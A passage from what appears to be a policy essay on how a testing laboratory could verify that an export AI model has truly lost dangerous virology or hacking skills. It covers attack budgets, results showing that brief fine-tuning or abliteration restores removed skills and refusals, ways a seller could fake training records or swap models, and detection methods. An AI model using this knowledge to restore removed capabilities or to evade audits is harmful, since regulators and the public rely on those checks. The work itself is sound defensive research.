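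The budget for attacks that try to restore the removed capability is the hardest part of the test to specify because researchers have no common unit for it. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing and effort as competing measures. A developer who reports that a model withstood 10,000 training steps may be describing an attack that costs $50. The laboratory could avoid this problem by setting separate limits on computing costs, training data and staff time.

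The parties also have to agree on what counts as success. Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tracked the probability the model gave to correct programs. When that probability had fallen by the same amount under each method, one method had destroyed 76 to 93 percent of the model's ability to write working Perl, and another only 8 to 15 percent. A test of hacking skill should therefore run the code that the model writes.

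### What the laboratory needs

Only the developer can supply the full version. A matching model trained without the dangerous material will rarely exist, so the laboratory will usually have to compare the export version with a rival model of similar general ability.

The laboratory also needs a control to show that its attacks can recover a removed capability, such as a copy of the full version after ordinary unlearning. Proud and Fram's standard required an attack to recover at least half of what an ordinary edit had removed. Planted capabilities would also test the attacks, and the laboratory could publish the share it detected.

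The laboratory has to keep its test questions secret, because a seller who has seen them can train a model to fail them. In biology, the questions themselves may also be dangerous, and so may the papers the laboratory collects for fine-tuning. The laboratory needs legal permission to hold this material and specialists who can judge it.

The laboratory's computers need strong protection because they will hold the full version, which the export rules are meant to keep from spreading, and any export version whose dangerous capability the laboratory has restored. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests using an isolated cluster trusted by both sides for a related kind of check. The developer could load its weights there without giving the laboratory a copy to take away, and the laboratory could run its questions without showing them to the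 developer.

Government institutes are the most obvious candidates for this work. The UK AI Security Institute has staff who have attacked filtered models, and CAISI has tested Fable 5's safeguards, although the public knows its findings only through Anthropic. CAISI is also in the same department as the officials who grant export licences, so a seller or a foreign government might doubt its independence. Specialist non-profits such as SecureBio could supply biology tests, but few could fine-tune a frontier model without help.

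Firms that test AI chips bound for China are not allowed to have a stake in the sale, and a private laboratory would need similar rules. Even then, a laboratory that depends on sellers for its fees has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay, and the alternatives. A simple improvement would be for the seller to pay the regulator, who then chooses the laboratory.

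### Attacks in order of cost

The easiest attacks change only the prompt. The laboratory can reword questions, change the answer format, include solved examples, or supply documents that contain the missing knowledge. It can then edit the weights without training, for example by abliteration. Next, it can fine-tune the model, first on unrelated text, then on related subjects, and finally on the removed subject. For tasks that a computer can grade, the laboratory should also try reinforcement learning.

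A model that resists one kind of attack may quickly fail against another. Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B to keep refusing questions about invented film directors after abliteration. The defended models still refused at least 89 percent of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing entirely. But eight steps of fine-tuning cut refusals to 20 percent or less in both groups.

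Retraining on only a few examples is worth testing separately. In five runs, Proud and Fram damaged Perl ability without much harm to other skills. All five models regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. A laboratory that started with 1,000 examples would have learned that the skill could come back, but not how few examples were needed.

Rounding can also make a gentle attack look like a failure. Developers usually train models with 32-bit numbers and release them with 16-bit ones, and the conversion erases very small changes to the weights. In Proud and Fram's gentlest attack, about 82 percent of the recovered Perl performance was lost when they tested the model at 16 bits. With a learning rate at least ten times higher, almost all of it remained. Rounding is therefore not a reliable defence, and the laboratory should score each attacked model at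 both precisions because a buyer can use either.

Repeating Hossain and colleagues' search for good settings, with 40 trials of each of nine attacks, would take 360 runs on a frontier model, or about $2.2 million if each run cost $6,000. The laboratory could reduce the cost by searching with small budgets first, then spending the full budget only on the most successful attacks. The researchers have published software that automates the search. They built it mainly to test refusals, but it can also test models that lack knowledge.

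### An invented example

Suppose a seller claims to have removed hazardous virology from a model. The seller promises that the model will score no more than 40 percent on a secret four-choice test after any attack using up to $2,000 of computing and 2,000 papers. The regulator wants 95 percent confidence in that promise. The full version scores 70 percent, the export version scores 27 percent, and guessing gives 25 percent.

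The laboratory fine-tunes the export version at three training budgets, the last well beyond what the claim covers. It trains the comparison model and its control the same way. All the figures are invented.

| Fine-tuning budget | Export version | Comparison model that never learned virology | Control: full version after ordinary unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| $100, 100 papers | 30% | 28% | 58% |
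| $2,000, 2,000 papers | 38% | 33% | 64% |
| $50,000, 50,000 papers | 61% | 57% | 67% |

The control shows that the attack works, since $100 was enough to undo most of the ordinary unlearning. The export version resisted the attack much better, scoring 38 percent at the budget in the claim, under the limit of 40 percent.

That isn't quite enough to pass. If the test had 1,000 questions, the upper limit on the model's true score, with 95 percent confidence, is about

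$$0.38 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.405$$

or 40.5 percent. The laboratory would have to ask more questions. If the score were still 38 percent on 2,000 questions, the upper limit would fall to 39.8 percent and the claim would pass. The laboratory must also choose its attack settings with a separate set of questions, because the highest of 40 scores on the same questions is partly luck.

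At $2,000 the export version gained 11 points and the comparison model gained 7, so knowledge left in the export version accounts for only about 4 points of the rise. The seller seems to have removed most of the virology, and the training taught some of it again.

When the laboratory spent $50,000 trying to recover the capability, the export version regained four-fifths of the full version's margin over guessing. This doesn't contradict the claim, but the laboratory should report it because some customers could easily afford to spend that much. It would state that the cheapest substantial recovery it found cost between $2,000 and $50,000.

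If the export version had jumped to 60 percent after $100 of training, as the control nearly did, the claim that the capability was removed would be false and the laboratory could stop testing. The model would still have scored 27 percent before that training, so the laboratory can't judge the claim by the first score.

### No successes in 300 tries

Hacking tasks need different arithmetic, because a model either completes the attack or fails and can rarely succeed by guessing. Suppose the laboratory has fine-tuned the export version and it then fails 300 independent tries. Setting $(1-p)^{300}$, the chance of this at a true success rate of $p$, to 5 percent gives

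$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

so the laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. Doctors use a shortcut for the same problem when they have not yet seen a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the upper limit as $3/n$ for $n$ cases without the event, provided that $n$ is above 30.

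The limit applies only to attacks like those the laboratory tried. If it made three fine-tuned copies and each failed all 100 tries, it has learned a lot about those copies but has tested only three training runs. If each run counts as one trial, the same formula gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63 percent, so more than half of similar training runs could produce a copy that succeeds. The 300 failures set no limit for kinds of attack the laboratory never tried, or for attacks with a larger budget.

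The tries may also not be independent. If the model makes the same mistake in all 300 tries at one task, the laboratory has learned little about other tasks. Spreading the tries over many tasks and many training runs costs more but supports a much broader claim.

### Tying the tested weights to the shipped weights

A seller could submit one model for testing and sell another. When the seller ships weights, the laboratory can prevent this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The laboratory puts the hash in its report, and a customs officer or the buyer can compute the hash of the delivered file and check that the two match.

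The hash has to cover every file in the delivery. Sellers often offer the same model at several levels of rounding, and each version has a different hash and may behave differently. A seller could also deliver the approved file and later send a small add-on that restores the capability, such as a module deleted under GRAM, and the approved file's hash would still match.

### Checking a hosted model from its answers

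A customer of a hosted model never receives a file to hash. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can advertise one model and serve another, such as a smaller model or a fine-tuned variant. Research on this mostly concerns providers who want to save money, but an exporter might secretly give a favoured customer the full version.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a hosted model's answers with those of a reference model. Both models answer the same prompts several times, with some randomness in their choice of words. The researchers then measure how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. In simplified form, the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is

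$$D = S_{AA} + S_{BB} - 2S_{AB}$$

where $S_{AA}$ is the average similarity between two answers from $A$, $S_{BB}$ is the same for $B$, and $S_{AB}$ compares an answer from each. If the models are the same, $D$ should be close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the tester shuffles the two sets of answers together and calculates it again many times.

The test typically had a 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as heavy rounding or hidden watermarks when it used about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 served models that differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

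At that price, a regulator could test a hosted export version every day. A difference doesn't show that the capability has returned, because the provider may only have rounded the weights to save money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to resellers of model access, adds that passing doesn't certify honest service, because the test covers only the samples compared. A provider could send ordinary requests to the export version and hacking requests to the full one. The laboratory should therefore include prompts about the removed subject and send them from accounts that look like customers'.

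*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for detecting providers who switch models for only some requests. The test checks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal setting. When a substitute handled 10 percent of requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. At that rate, an honest provider tested monthly would have about a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm should lead to an investigation before anyone withdraws a licence.

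### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area that even the computer's owner can't read or change, and sign a statement of what they ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this for testing models:

1. The developer loads its encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor loads an encrypted test.
2. The processor runs the test and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the weights, test code and test data. Anyone can read this record.
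3. When customers later use the model in another protected area, the hardware checks that the weights have the same hash and signs each answer.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. The method would also catch a provider who diverted only the hacking requests to another model, because those answers would lack the right signature. If the export version depends on classifiers, the signed software would have to include them.

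The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rounded to 4 bits, at only about 2 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the unrounded model on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times, but when they wrote, such protection did not extend across several chips, and a frontier model would need several. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such protections.

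The prototype ran only ordinary question-and-answer tests. To use it for a complete check, the laboratory would have to fine-tune the model inside the protected area, which needs much more memory and computing power. It might be more practical to run the attacks on an isolated cluster, then use the secure hardware to show customers that they are getting the tested model.

### Why the final weights can't show how they were made

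A seller may also make claims about its method, for example that it never trained the model on any virology. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can prove such a claim from the final weights.

In each training step, a developer changes the model's weights by an amount averaged over a small batch of examples. Different batches can give almost the same average. A developer that trained on a forbidden document and recorded every step could search for batches without the document that would have produced the same changes, then rewrite the record to use them. The new record would lead to the same weights, so the weights would be consistent with training either with or without the document. Thudi and colleagues made such substitutions on standard models and datasets, allowing a small error at each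 step to match ordinary variation between computers.

"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed. The paper concerns privacy law, under which a person may demand that a company remove their data. An export regulator has a somewhat easier task, because it can test a bounded claim by attacking the weights, whatever the model's history. But the paper's argument does rule out proving removal by showing that an unlearned model's weights are close to those of a model that never saw the data.

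### Checking the training record

Choi and colleagues propose a way to check a developer's account of its training data. It makes false records of the kind that Thudi and colleagues describe much harder to produce:

1. The developer computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to set both the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character later, the required order is completely different.
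2. It saves copies of the model at regular points during training.
3. The checker takes a small sample of the data and tests whether each copy has learned the text that it was supposed to have just read.
4. The checker repeats the training between some of the saved copies and compares the results.

The third step relies on a kind of short-term memory. For a document $d$ and a saved copy with weights $W$, the checker calculates

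$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \bar{\ell}(W) - \ell(d, W)$$

where $\ell(d, W)$ is the model's loss on the document and $\bar{\ell}(W)$ is its average loss on text that it never trained on. In experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters, this difference was usually largest just after the model had read the document and then slowly shrank. A developer who invents a saved copy, or skips some of the declared data, disturbs that pattern.

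Sampling 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent of the computing used for training, not counting any repeated training. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, that would still take about 1.1 million hours on an H100 chip and cost more than $4 million at $4 an hour.

A seller might claim to have filtered out virology but secretly train on some. This is the lie that matters most in an export case, and the method is weakest against it because the checker can't test the model's memory of undisclosed documents. Choi and colleagues could detect undeclared data when it added substantially to one stretch of training, such as 5 percent extra code (about 25 million tokens in their set-up), but they say their tests would miss a modest amount hidden in a few stretches. A few million tokens might be enough to matter, judging by how little training brought filtered models back to normal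 on medical text. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve the general skills that hacking depends on.

For the fine-tuning that follows, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has the developer seal a record of every step with a hash before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat, so the developer can't alter the record after learning what will be checked. A valid hash shows only that the record hasn't changed, so the auditor still has to repeat the computation to check whether the record was accurate when it was sealed.

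Random checks work well only when the cheating is widespread. If an auditor picks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of choosing at least one false step is 5 percent when there is one, 23 percent when there are five and 41 percent when there are ten. The auditor may have to repeat several earlier steps to check a chosen one, which improves the odds. Still, a few examples can undo some kinds of unlearning, so a seller might need to hide very few steps. If the seller records a harmful dataset and trains on it as stated, the replay will match, and the auditor has to find the problem by reading the data.

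Training records are most useful for choosing attacks. If they show that the seller filtered papers but not textbooks, the laboratory can fine-tune on textbook material first. Even accurate records can't replace the attacks, because a model may learn a dangerous skill from data that everyone considered harmless.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues already recommend much of this for developers of open-weight models. Under their framework, a developer should simulate tampering before release by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights and changing its activations. Auditors should have full access to the model's weights and internal workings. The developer should also compare the model with existing tools and closed models to estimate how much danger the release adds.

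The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. A green model is acceptable even if someone maliciously alters it, and the developer can publish the weights. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as staged release or access only for approved users. If the model is red, the developer suspends its release. Yellow probably fits an export version sold to a single foreign company best, since the framework includes controlled downloads among the options for that zone.

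Tse and colleagues also say that a developer should re-test the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, the model's design, its use of tools or the form of release. The list is sensible, but it may be hard to tell which parts a change affects. For example, Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on code changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles. A laboratory would be safer repeating every attack that needs few resources after each update and reserving the more demanding ones for larger changes.

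Even a strong simulated attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, so the framework's claim that tampering simulations give tighter upper bounds is less convincing.

The framework also doesn't say how strong the simulated attacker should be. It describes four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with money and computing comparable to a model developer's. It sets no limit on dollars, computing or data for any of them, and leaves the risk threshold to a holistic judgment. Even the budget for a single machine could vary widely. Eight H100 chips at $4 an hour each cost about $11,000 for two weeks and about $280,000 for a year. The last group could train its own model from scratch, so no export version could pass a test against it. The regulator has to choose a weaker attacker and set its budget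 without guidance from the framework.
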